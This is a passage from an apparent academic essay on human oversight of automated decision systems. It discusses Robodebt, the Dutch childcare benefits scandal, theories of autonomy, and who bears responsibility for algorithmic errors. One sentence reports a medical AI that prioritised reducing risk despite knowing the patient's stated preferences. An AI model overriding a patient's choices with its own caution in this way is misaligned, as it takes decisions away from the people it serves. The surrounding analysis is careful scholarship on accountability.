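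The institution eventually answered for the scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging, and the prime minister apologised (APRA, 2024). In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found 97 breaches of its code of conduct. Two former department heads committed 25 of them and ten unnamed officials committed the other 72, according to AAP's *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*. One of the department heads had failed to seek legal advice or respond properly to whistleblowers. AAP also reports that some senior staff deflected accountability after giving junior staff unsustainable workloads. The commission held no single person accountable for the scheme as a whole, and taxpayers covered the cost.

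An official who averaged the woman's income by hand would have produced the same false debt. Centrelink's staff had protected people earlier because their instructions were to look into a discrepancy before treating it as a debt. Restoring that protection would have required changing the instructions as well as bringing back the staff. The lawyer quoted by IDM is therefore only partly right to sum up the Royal Commission as saying that there should have been a human in the loop.

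### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch scandal over childcare benefits involved more advanced software, but much of the harm came from rules and practices that did not require an algorithm. For years the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay money they could not afford. A missing signature could cost a family its whole allowance for the year. Officials based this all-or-nothing rule on their reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who had used a childminding agency under suspicion.

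The software was a risk model that learned from past cases and scored applications for the allowance. Officials then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later ruled its use unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation for a high score. They therefore couldn't tell whether the model had flagged an application because it was suspicious or because the parent was foreign.

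Parents could object, but both the tax authority and the courts' reading of the law were against them. Carney cites Maarten Bouwmeester's research on why controls on automated welfare decisions fail. The reasons include opaque systems, complicated redress procedures, a lack of legal aid and political pressure to be strict with claimants. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

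Officials checked the Dutch model's results, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme had removed most of the people who used to check. Both governments still wronged people on a huge scale because those who set the rules ignored objections to them.

### A two-stage remedy

Green proposes that agencies get approval before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. In the first stage, the agency would have to justify its plan in writing. Green would prohibit some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision requires individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by its performance in rigorous, open tests.

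In the benefits office, software could work out a weekly payment from a published table with almost no supervision, because the task needs little judgement and the results are easy to test. Deciding whether a claimant has committed fraud needs a lot of judgement, so Green would leave that decision to people. They would see a fraud score only if it were reliable and research showed that it improved their decisions.

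The office would also have to test its overseers. Green suggests trying the arrangement in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with caseworkers, and monitoring it once it is in use. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, which the public or an elected body must approve. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. American federal agencies could use their existing procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them.

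A written justification might well have stopped Robodebt. To defend averaging, the department would have had to claim that recipients' incomes were steady, but Carney notes that the government already held data showing they were not. A test on a few hundred old cases would have shown the problem.

But Green's remedy relies on the institutions that failed. The Public Service Commission found that one department head had not kept her minister fully informed, and officials who keep things from a minister can also keep them from the public. Carney describes an almost total breakdown of Australia's checks, including its tribunals and ombudsman offices. He adds that all three main kinds of accountability, including preventive procedures such as America's open hearings on new rules, have failed against similar welfare systems abroad. Voters may also approve a harsh scheme because they don't expect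 it to apply to them.

Progress since the scandal has been patchy. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the Australian government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complains that nothing has come of two important ones, a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It adds that in some newer programs a reviewer can only order the system to decide again. Carney thinks individual appeals are adequate again, but he finds little that would prevent another large-scale failure.

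### Why one person's power to refuse still matters

Defenders of individual authority can reply that institutions act only through people. Different people approved the averaging rule, programmed it and signed the letters. Twelve officials committed the 97 breaches, and each of them could have acted differently. If staff had been entitled to refuse to raise a debt without evidence, the scheme could have run only if someone had overruled each of them in writing.

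Noticing that a whole system is faulty is a different task from catching its individual errors, which overseers do badly. A caseworker who is bad at finding the one wrong flag in fifty may still see that the office has no evidence for the debts it is claiming, and she doesn't have to predict fraud better than the software to see it. Staff saw what was wrong with Robodebt because the error was simple arithmetic. They would have much more trouble with a model like the Dutch one, whose reasons staff never saw, so this argument is weaker for complex systems.

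Individual refusal also has drawbacks. A caseworker might refuse to apply a lawful rule because she dislikes it, or refuse to help a claimant she dislikes.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Green objects to blanket rules that accept any system as long as a person oversees it, but he would keep human oversight where evidence supports it. He would not give operators complete immunity either. He would judge them by whether the agency should have been using the system and whether anyone could reasonably have done the oversight it expected. An overseer who can refuse is part of a well-run institution, but one who is given the duty to prevent harm without the means to do so becomes a crumple zone.

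### What a deployer would have to fund and permit

The deployer bears most of the cost of those means, and time is the most expensive of them. A caseworker who rules on 60 files in a working day of seven and a half hours has seven and a half minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes half an hour, a caseworker can rule on only 15 a day, and the office needs four times as many caseworkers. Their salaries could easily cancel the savings that justified the software. An office that promises careful review should therefore be able to show that it has budgeted for enough caseworkers.

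To recognise a bad rule, caseworkers also need to know how often appeals against similar flags succeed for each kind of case, which the records behind a single claim don't show. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to explain their automated processes in plain language and publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Those experts may see a pattern that nobody in the agency has time to look for.

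Protecting staff from reprisal takes comparatively few resources, but managers may find it harder to accept. AAP's *Robodebt officials lost their way and broke the rules* describes a workplace with intimidating leaders, where staff felt unable to raise problems and criticism was seen as holding up government policy. A formal right to object would have given those staff little protection. An office could let staff report concerns to an outside body, keep override rates out of individual appraisals, and require any manager who disciplines an objector to show that the objection was not the reason.

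The last requirement is the power to suspend the system, because overruling flags one at a time leaves a bad rule in place. Any caseworker might be able to hold a single payment decision for a few days, while a designated officer outside the line of management could halt a whole category of flags. To restart it, the head of the office would have to sign a statement explaining why the rule is lawful and accurate. The head could therefore quickly overrule a caseworker who objects to everything. The signed statement would also record who decided to continue, so that nobody could later shift responsibility to junior staff. Payments should continue during a suspension so that claimants don't go hungry.

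All of this strengthens the worker against the deployer, but the claimant still depends on both. She needs powers of her own, such as legal aid and a say for advocacy groups before a scheme begins. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended consulting such groups about compliance programs. Successful appeals could also suspend a rule. For example, if a tribunal rejected the same rule in three cases, the office would have to stop applying it to anyone until a court or the legislature settled the matter. This requirement would have halted Robodebt after the first few successful appeals, including for the hundreds of thousands of people who never appealed.

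## Objections to autonomy as the governing value

Giving claimants legal aid and a way to halt a bad rule takes power from the managers of the benefits office, and so from the voters whose government appointed them. Anyone who defends this in the name of autonomy has to say whose autonomy matters more, and the decide-to-delegate principle doesn't rank one group's autonomy above another's. Philosophers have also found other faults in the principle that would remain even if people always decided as accurately as machines.

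### When one person's autonomy conflicts with another's

When a hospital buys software that recommends treatments for prostate cancer, patients, doctors and taxpayers can all appeal to autonomy, though they want different things. A patient may want to know whether the software influenced his doctor's advice. The doctor may want to choose her own tools without spending ten minutes of every appointment explaining them. Taxpayers may want the hospital to treat more people for the same money.

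Even people who care only about the patient's autonomy can disagree about what it requires. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) examines the argument that doctors must tell patients about such software to protect shared decision-making. Shared decision-making is a middle way between doctors deciding for patients and doctors giving patients the facts and leaving them to decide alone. The software might rank treatments by survival when the patient cares more about side effects, and a doctor who can't follow how the software produced the ranking couldn't explain it to the patient.

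The paper disputes this argument, holding that the threat from built-in values is negligible as long as the doctor knows what those values are and discusses the decision responsibly with the patient. That condition is demanding, because doctors can't explain how the developer weighed survival against side effects if they don't know themselves, and patients can't ask about software they haven't heard of.

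Autonomy also conflicts with the other principles of medical ethics. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI that prioritized reducing risk even though it had the patient's stated preferences. It also points out that justice requires balancing one patient's needs against how a health system distributes its resources.

Defenders can reply that every broad principle leads to conflicts, and that people settle them by judging what is at stake. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) treat respect for autonomy as a strong duty that only a weightier duty can override. They borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which restricting someone's religion is a serious matter, while making them stop at a red light hardly violates their autonomy.

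Ranking people's claims to autonomy by their stakes and roles usually puts the patient before the doctor, because it is his body and her professional discretion exists for his benefit. The public may decide which treatments to fund, but it may not force one on him. This ranking is sensible, but it depends on a judgement that isn't part of the principle of autonomy. It also can't settle cases where the stakes are equal, such as when two patients need the last intensive care bed.

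Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the operator, such as the judge or caseworker. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. In the benefits office, this view would give the claimant priority over the caseworker.

Ji also asks what makes that person's choice a real one, using a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they know they are making a life-changing decision and know what alternative they are giving up. They convert when pressure moves them into a new outlook, and they drift when small steps commit them to a path before they notice. Ji worries that AI can make conversion and drift look like opting.

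Suppose the benefits office also uses software to suggest training courses. A claimant who once hoped to be a nurse sees three courses, all for warehouse work, because the software classes nursing as unrealistic for someone with her record. She picks one. Two years later she drives a forklift, though she never decided against nursing. Someone with a nurse in the family might have ignored the list. Ji expects the harm to be greatest for people who have few trusted advisers and would find it hard to recover from a wrong choice.

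Ji wants systems to show which questions about a person's future no prediction can settle, and to give guidance that fits the person's circumstances. Institutions should also record the assumptions behind a recommendation and help people regain options it closed off. In this case, the office might have to pay for a nursing access course.

The argument is theoretical, and Ji offers no test for telling an illusory choice from an ordinary one based on imperfect advice. A human careers adviser might also have steered the claimant towards the warehouse. Ji accepts that outside influences always shape people's ambitions, but objects that AI can turn a vague hope into a settled plan too fast. It is unclear what pace would be acceptable. Ji's approach also doesn't determine which of two patients should get the last bed, since both are decision subjects. Anyone who applies the principle of human autonomy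 therefore needs a separate rule for whose autonomy comes first.

### Delegation as an exercise of autonomy

Many people would rather have someone they trust choose their pension. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2014) argues that an institution that makes them choose anyway may be acting paternalistically, which he calls "choice-requiring paternalism". In his view, whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how harmful mistakes would be.

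Suppose choosing a pension takes someone £200 worth of time, and her mistakes cost her £500 on average. An adviser charges £100 and makes mistakes that cost her £300 on average. She saves £300 by delegating. If the adviser earns commission on bad pensions and the mistakes cost her £900, she loses £300 by delegating.

This objection also applies to the decide-to-delegate principle, which lets people hand over decisions but requires that they be able to take them back. That requirement can exclude the people who would gain most from delegating. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, notes that self-driving cars could give elderly and disabled people more freedom to travel, but only if the car makes the driving decisions itself. If someone in the car had to be able to take the wheel, a blind passenger could not travel alone. In a car that drives itself, she can still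 choose the destination or tell the car to stop, which is probably the control she wants.

Some people have good reason not to want the power to reverse a decision. A gambler who asks her bank to block payments to betting sites for six months wants a block that she can't lift when she is tempted to bet.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin questioned the value of extra options in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, he thought an extra option could make people worse off even if they were free to decline it. One of his examples is prenatal testing. Once a test can detect a condition such as Down's syndrome and the law allows abortion, having a child with the condition becomes more a matter of choice. Parents who never wanted that choice now have to make it, and other people may hold them responsible for the result. A class discussion at Pomona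 College added that society may then disown its own responsibility.

Something similar could happen if the benefits office let claimants opt out of fraud screening. An honest claimant who opts out to protect her privacy may look as if she has something to hide. If she stays in and the software wrongly flags her, the office can tell her that she agreed to the screening. She might be better off if nobody could opt out.

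Dworkin's cases show that more choice is not always better, but they do not show that people should have less of it. The office could avoid the problem by not telling caseworkers who has opted out, and by treating a claimant who stays in exactly as if she had never had the option. The gambler's block ends after six months, so she has only suspended her power to decide. These cases count against the word "always" in AI4People's wording, but not against most of the principle.

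The duty to preserve skill is harder to defend against the charge of paternalism. A radiologist who has read scans for 20 years might rather spend her time talking to patients. If software now reads scans as well as she does, and she doesn't mind that her own ability will fade, it is unclear whether the hospital may make her practise.

If the hospital's reason is that practice will make her more self-governing, it is overruling her about her own life. She will lose autonomy in one area of skill, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that "autonomy" can also describe a person as a whole. In that sense she may become more autonomous, because she spends her days on work she values.

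Laitinen and Sahlgren count "cognitive heteronomy", willingly deferring to someone else instead of forming one's own judgement, as an obstacle to autonomy. They want systems to discourage it, but also not to interfere with people's decisions about what is best for themselves. A system can't do both for a radiologist who has decided that deferring to the software is best for her. The conflict disappears if systems should discourage only blind deference, and Laitinen and Sahlgren do accept that people can consent autonomously to another's guidance.

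The hospital might say instead that the radiologist owes it to herself to keep the skill. But a person who is owed a duty can normally waive it, so she could release herself whenever she liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes one way around this paradox: treating the development of one's talents as part of a duty to promote other people's good, as when a surgeon does hand exercises. Even if the radiologist does have a duty to herself, it is hard to see why her employer should enforce it.

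The hospital has a better reason to make her practice reading scans without the software, which is to protect her patients. If the software fails on a Saturday night when she is the only radiologist on duty, someone with a head injury will need her to read the scan. The hospital can require practice for this reason without claiming to know what is good for her. The duty comes with the job, so she can end it by moving to a different one.

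Not every radiologist has to practise working unaided, since the skill only has to be available when it is needed. If the hospital employs ten radiologists and needs three who can work without the software, the other seven do not need to keep up the skill. The hospital should name the three and pay for their practice time, because it gains from the software.

The radiologist's own interests still matter in one way, because skills fade slowly and she could lose one that she would have chosen to keep if anyone had asked her. The hospital can guard against this by asking her once a year, while the skill is still easy to recover, whether she still wants to let it go.

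The paternalism objection rules out any general duty to stay skilled for one's own good. It is much weaker in hospitals, cockpits and benefits offices, where a lost skill harms other people.

### Choices that depend on social conditions

A principle about individual choice works best for people who already have decent options. Feminist philosophers have long been interested in people who lack such options, and many defend "relational" accounts of autonomy, which treat people as shaped by their relationships and social position. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) is a standard reference.

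The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes one of the field's hard cases, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She willingly buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and treats her own interests as less important than his. Under some popular theories, she must count as autonomous because she wholeheartedly endorses her deference. Many feminists reject that conclusion because the society that taught her to defer also taught her to approve of deferring.

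Relational theorists disagree about the role of society in autonomy. Some give causal accounts, in which relationships and upbringing help or hinder the development of autonomy, while others give constitutive accounts, in which social conditions are part of what autonomy is. For example, Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people must have actual power over the important choices in their lives, so a slave is not autonomous even if he thinks clearly.

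Suppose a claimant agrees to automated screening because otherwise she will have no income. A causal theorist would ask whether poverty has damaged her ability to decide. Oshana could say that she lacks autonomy in this matter even if she reasons perfectly. Explaining the software to her would change very little, because she would still have no other way to pay the rent. The decide-to-delegate principle does not address this problem, because she knew what she was agreeing to and may withdraw at any time.

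One danger of Oshana's view is that officials may decide poor people's choices needn't count because bad conditions have taken away their autonomy. Uma Narayan raises a similar concern about the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. The women said these practices limited their education and mobility, but they also valued the modesty and standing that veiling gave them. Narayan refuses to treat them as dupes. She would count a choice as autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult, has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and is not under outright coercion.

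Narayan deliberately sets a low standard because she wants to limit the state's power to interfere. Her standard suits the question of whether an official may overrule a claimant. A more demanding standard, such as Oshana's, is needed to judge whether the office has given the claimant a fair choice. If each standard is used for its own question, the claimant's agreement can protect her from officials who think they know better, without excusing an office that left her no alternative.

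The relational objection succeeds against a principle that concerns only the moment of choice, but it is not a reason to give up autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren already include money, legal standing, information and culture among the things people need to be autonomous. Tiribelli, in *The AI Ethics Principle of Autonomy in Health Recommender Systems*, redefines the principle in relational terms and considers what this means for software that supports healthy ageing.

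Some critics find the whole debate too Western. Fossa reports that Mhlambi and Tiribelli, among others, object to its individualism and want it to draw on cultures with a more relational understanding of autonomy. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* notes that some societies emphasise communal welfare and others individual autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept part of this objection, since they think any demand for universal respect for autonomy relies on a particular understanding of it.

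This is a good reason for international codes to allow different arrangements. A hospital might let a patient's family decide with her whether to rely on a diagnostic system. But the patient may not share her society's preference for family decisions, so someone should ask her in private whether she wants her family involved.

### Whether a machine can respect anyone

A code that requires AI systems to respect human autonomy seems to require something impossible, because respect is an attitude and machines don't have attitudes. In *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen imagine someone whose walk is cut short by a pushy salesperson, a fallen tree or a broken delivery robot. All three block the walker equally, but only the salesperson can be acting wrongly.

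They argue that the robot still differs from the tree. A clock ought to show the right time, and a heart ought to pump blood, although neither has a duty to do so. A slow clock is defective but not guilty of anything. Philosophers call such standards "ought-to-be" norms, as opposed to the "ought-to-do" norms that apply to moral agents. Likewise, a delivery robot ought to be such that it doesn't block people's way.

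Laitinen and Sahlgren work out what an AI system ought to be like by first asking what a person in its place would owe to those affected. A person ought not to manipulate a customer into buying something, so an AI shopping assistant ought to be one that doesn't. The standards for people and machines can differ. People needn't sacrifice themselves for others, but machines presumably have no right to self-preservation, so a robot might have to drive itself into a canal to avoid hitting a child.

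These norms imply duties for people. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, and shops ought to warn customers about unreliable ones. For AI, the duties fall on engineers, sellers, users, maintenance staff and legislators.

One answer to the objection that the codes require the impossible is that "the system must respect autonomy" can mean that people must build and run the system to a certain standard. That standard depends on what happens to the people affected, so it can apply equally to systems that take on the role of an agent and to those that people use as tools. *Human autonomy at risk* (2024) distinguishes between these two kinds of system.

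This reply doesn't answer Susienka, who thinks that a defendant is entitled to be recognised as a person by somebody. A sentencing program could meet every design standard without anyone recognising the defendant in this way. The reply also doesn't settle what the standard should be. If autonomy means deciding without interference, a budgeting app should let its user spend as she likes, but if it means acting on considered reasons, the app should perhaps make her stop and think first.

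### Safety, justice or non-domination instead

If autonomy causes so much trouble, supporters of responsibility, skill and public trust might do better to defend them on other grounds.

Safety is the simplest alternative to autonomy as the governing value. A hospital needs people who can read scans when the software fails, and it needs to know who was in charge so that it can prevent the next failure. Neither need depends on a theory of self-government. But if a second, independent program turned out to be a more reliable backup than a tired radiologist, safety would be a reason to use the program. Safety also gives patients no say over which risks are worth taking.

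Justice helps with the conflicts autonomy leaves unresolved, because it concerns how to weigh people's claims against each other. It can explain why an office that saves money through automation should compensate the people its software harms, and why those people shouldn't all come from one kind of family. This gives the public a reason for trust that accuracy alone doesn't provide. However, officials could in theory work out a perfectly fair distribution of benefits without consulting any claimants.

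The third alternative is non-domination, an ideal from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known defender today is Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree.

Suppose the benefits office has accurate software and well-meaning managers, and no honest claimant ever loses a payment. The managers could still lower the score at which the software flags a claim, without telling anyone or giving a reason. Claimants are safe and fairly treated only as long as the managers remain well-meaning. To end that dependence, the office would have to publish its rules and submit to an outside body that can overturn its decisions. Ji describes a similar idea in research by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who argue that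 people need a dependable ability to reverse unfavourable decisions in many different circumstances.

Non-domination can support all three promises. It places responsibility on the managers, because they hold the power. It gives a reason to preserve skill outside the office, since a tribunal can't check the office if it needs the office's software to assess a claim. It also supports public trust, because people have better reason to trust power when they can challenge it.

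It also avoids some of the earlier objections, because it doesn't require anyone to make choices or practise skills for their own good. Where people's wishes conflict, it directs attention to who has power over whom, so a manager's wish to automate doesn't count equally with a claimant's wish to challenge the result. It can also apply to small influences. Fossa discusses Danaher's notion of "algorithmic micro-domination", which may arise when software filters people's options, steers them with incentives or makes choices for them.

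But non-domination explains little about the forklift driver's case. She may have drifted into a life she never properly considered even if the training software's rules were public, she could have appealed against its suggestions, and no official had unchecked power over her. Of the values considered, only autonomy explains what she has lost.

Non-domination may not be wholly independent of autonomy either. Many people would say that living under a kind master is bad because we ought to run our own lives. A republican could say instead that domination denies people equal standing. That reason is enough to condemn unchecked power in a benefits office, but it is a weaker basis for a patient's right to refuse an operation, because a hospital could deny that right to every patient equally, under published rules and with a fair appeal.

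## Who can fairly be held responsible for an automated decision

The managers of the benefits office can buy the software, set its cut-off and switch it off, and that power seems a reason to blame them when it wrongs someone. They may not know what the software will do, though, and it is usually unfair to blame people for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. So the first promise, that responsibility stays with those who hold the power, depends on what they knew as well as what they were allowed to do.

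Blame usually requires both control and knowledge. The person must have been able to choose what to do, and the choice must have made a difference to the outcome (the control condition). They must also have known the relevant facts or be at fault for not knowing them (the knowledge condition). For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning has an excuse, unless they had skipped three inspections.

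### Machines that learn

With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets both conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. An owner who burns the house down while using the candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no owner could have expected that. With more complicated machines, the operator learns what to expect from the operating manual and so gains control.

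No manual can specify everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular delay.

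Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can find any mistake in it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so people have to test it to infer what it has learned. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so they have to make mistakes to improve. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

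Matthias's argument is convincing for a single error but much less convincing for the risk of errors. The manufacturer knows that the lift will strand some passengers, even though it can't know which ones. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge because it can't guarantee that a particular mistake won't happen. In a footnote he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without advertising its dangers, but called this "a different point".

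Nobody can predict which honest claimants a benefits office's software will flag, but the office's managers can know before they sign the contract that it will flag some, and they can decide what happens to those people. Because the managers control the arrangement, they can fairly be asked to answer for it.

Matthias's argument also depends on the kind of system. If the developer retrains a fraud model only once a year, the office can test each version before using it. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines for tasks such as traffic control, but a benefits office can go back to checking claims by hand as long as it still has people who know how.

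### Sparrow's three candidates

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *Killer Robots* by considering who could be blamed if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers could say they had warned the army of the weapon's limits, and that a system able to choose for itself may choose something they never intended. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the more freedom the weapon has, the less fair it is to blame the officer for what it does. The machine can't take the blame either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.

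Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He found that none of the three candidates he considered qualified, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument by elimination needs a complete list of candidates, but it leaves out the officials who approved the weapon for use. Sparrow also dismisses the commander too quickly. Someone who lets a dangerous dog off its lead doesn't choose whom it bites, but has still done something wrong. Sparrow could reply that recklessness is a lesser wrong than bombing prisoners on purpose, so blaming the commander for recklessness leaves part of the crime unaccounted for. That seems right, and the difference matters a great deal in a war crimes trial. It matters less for a stopped benefit payment, because the office owes the claimant an explanation and her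 money even if nobody intended the error.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it is bad

Daniel Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the gap appears only if responsibility is a single thing that people either have or lack. Following the philosopher David Shoemaker, he separates several kinds. An action may reflect someone's character, require them to give reasons for it, or make them a fair target for anger or sanctions. When one kind of response is out of place, another may still be fitting. Tigard thinks these ways of holding someone responsible are flexible enough to cover machines too, since people can correct, restrict or withdraw a faulty system.

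This is helpful because the head of the benefits office can explain what went wrong and repay the claimant without first finding a culprit, even if nobody deserves blame. But Matthias and Sparrow were mainly asking about blame, and Tigard's reply shows only that the claimant can still get an answer when nobody is to blame. Retraining the software would be a poor response to a woman who has lost her flat and wants to know who is to blame.

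In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can arise but argues that some are welcome. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, every option leaves somebody with a legitimate complaint. People cope with such choices by pretending that there was a right answer, making one person carry the whole burden, or passing the decision to somebody else. Each has drawbacks, and a doctor who has to choose may feel guilty for years about a decision nobody could have got right. Danaher thinks that delegating some of these choices to machines could spare people that burden.

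His argument doesn't cover wrongful fraud flags, because those cases have a right answer. The claimant was honest, and somebody could have found that out. Choosing the cut-off is closer to a tragic choice, but a responsibility gap there would be too convenient for those in charge. A minister who would hesitate to announce how many honest people will lose their payments might happily let a developer set a default cut-off. Even for the hospital bed, drawing lots would relieve the doctor just as well as an automated decision, and both families would understand how it worked.

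### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners began asking for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define it by two necessary conditions. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper extends this process to include machines. A person may therefore control a decision from far away and long before it is made, provided that the people and machines together form such a process.

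Tracking, the first condition, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The definition borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which is concerned with what someone would believe if the facts were different. For the benefits office, this gives three tests:

- if a claim were fraudulent, the office would stop the payment;
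- if the claim were honest, the office would not stop it;
- if the legislature changed its reasons, for example by deciding that gifts from relatives don't count as income, the office's decisions would change accordingly.

A system with a good record can still fail these tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that classified photographs of wolves and huskies very well. Researchers found that it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud model could make the same mistake if claimants with undeclared jobs often received irregular transfers in the past. It would then flag irregular transfers, including money sent by a claimant's sister for a funeral.

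The condition allows systems that work with probabilities, but someone has to decide how reliable they must be. People can also meet the condition by changing where a system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists. The benefits office could likewise keep any claim with a large one-off payment out of the software.

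Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect people. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The name comes from the way people trace blame back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

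The two requirements, understanding a system and accepting responsibility for its outcomes, can easily be met by different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Even if all of them act in good faith, there is a responsibility gap because nobody meets both requirements. To prevent this, operators have a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy.

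Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good decisions. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack, is fully in control and fully to blame. Similarly, an official who knew that averaging incomes would produce false debts, and used it anyway to raise money, would have had meaningful control over Robodebt.

### Who answers for a wrongful flag

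The case of the claimant who lost her flat needs more detail before anyone can apportion responsibility. Suppose that the developer's tests showed the software often misclassifies one-off gifts as wages. The developer put this in an appendix to the manual and assumed that caseworkers would catch the errors. The managers had the manual but read only the page that gave the accuracy as 98%. They set a target of 60 files a day and let payments stop before anyone had spoken to the claimant. The software flagged this claimant because it classified her sister's contribution to a funeral as wages. The caseworker's screen showed a fraud score but not the bank entries, and she confirmed the flag after a few minutes, which stopped the payments.

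| | Knew or could have known | Could change | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software mistakes gifts for wages | The model, the screen and the place of the warning | Selling software with a known fault and a warning few buyers would notice |
| Managers | The fault, had they read the appendix; the time allowed for each file | The purchase, the cut-off, the workload and whether payments stop before a hearing | Using the software without working safeguards, and the harm that followed |
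| Caseworker | Flags can be wrong, and she had not seen the evidence | This one decision, if she could get the file and the time to read it | Confirming without evidence, so far as she had a real chance to ask for it |

Most of the blame falls on the managers, although the case resembles the story of the programmers and the commanders. The developer understood the fault but left the consequences to the office, while the managers accepted that benefits were their business but didn't know about the fault. However, they could have understood it, because they had the manual. Their ignorance is like the skipped inspections, so it leaves no gap in responsibility. If the developer had hidden the test results, more of the blame would fall on the developer.

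The caseworker's share of responsibility depends on how much time and information she had, which an outsider could easily miss. Approving the flag unread was careless if she had half an hour and could see the transfer on her screen. But if she had seven minutes and no access to the account, blaming her would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The office required a caseworker to approve the decision, but her approval met neither condition. It didn't make the outcome respond to the reason that mattered, since the office would have stopped the same payment without her. Nor could anyone trace the outcome to her understanding, because she knew less about the software than anybody else involved. A program that calculates weekly payments from a published table could meet both conditions without anyone approving its results, as long as its makers had tested it and a named official understood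 it and took responsibility for it.

An automated decision can still be wrong without anyone being to blame. Suppose that on Monday a bank changes how it labels transfers, and on Tuesday the software starts flagging honest people as a result. If the bank gave no notice and the office was monitoring its results sensibly, nobody is to blame for Tuesday's mistakes, though the office still owes those claimants an explanation and their money. If forty of them have complained by Friday, anyone who has ignored the complaints can be blamed.

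So whoever has the power to delegate a decision must explain and repair what goes wrong, but they deserve blame only if they also knew about the danger or had a fair chance to find out. Managers who want to keep the first promise would therefore have to make sure they know how the system fails, as well as keeping the right to turn it off.

### How support systems affect an overseer's sense of responsibility

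Tracing requires overseers to recognise that they are partly responsible for the outcome. Software that helps them may make them less likely to recognise this, especially when it narrows their options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me*, recruiting 280 people online and analysing the data of 274.

Each participant oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather or a broken camera. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos the correct action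 was always available, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

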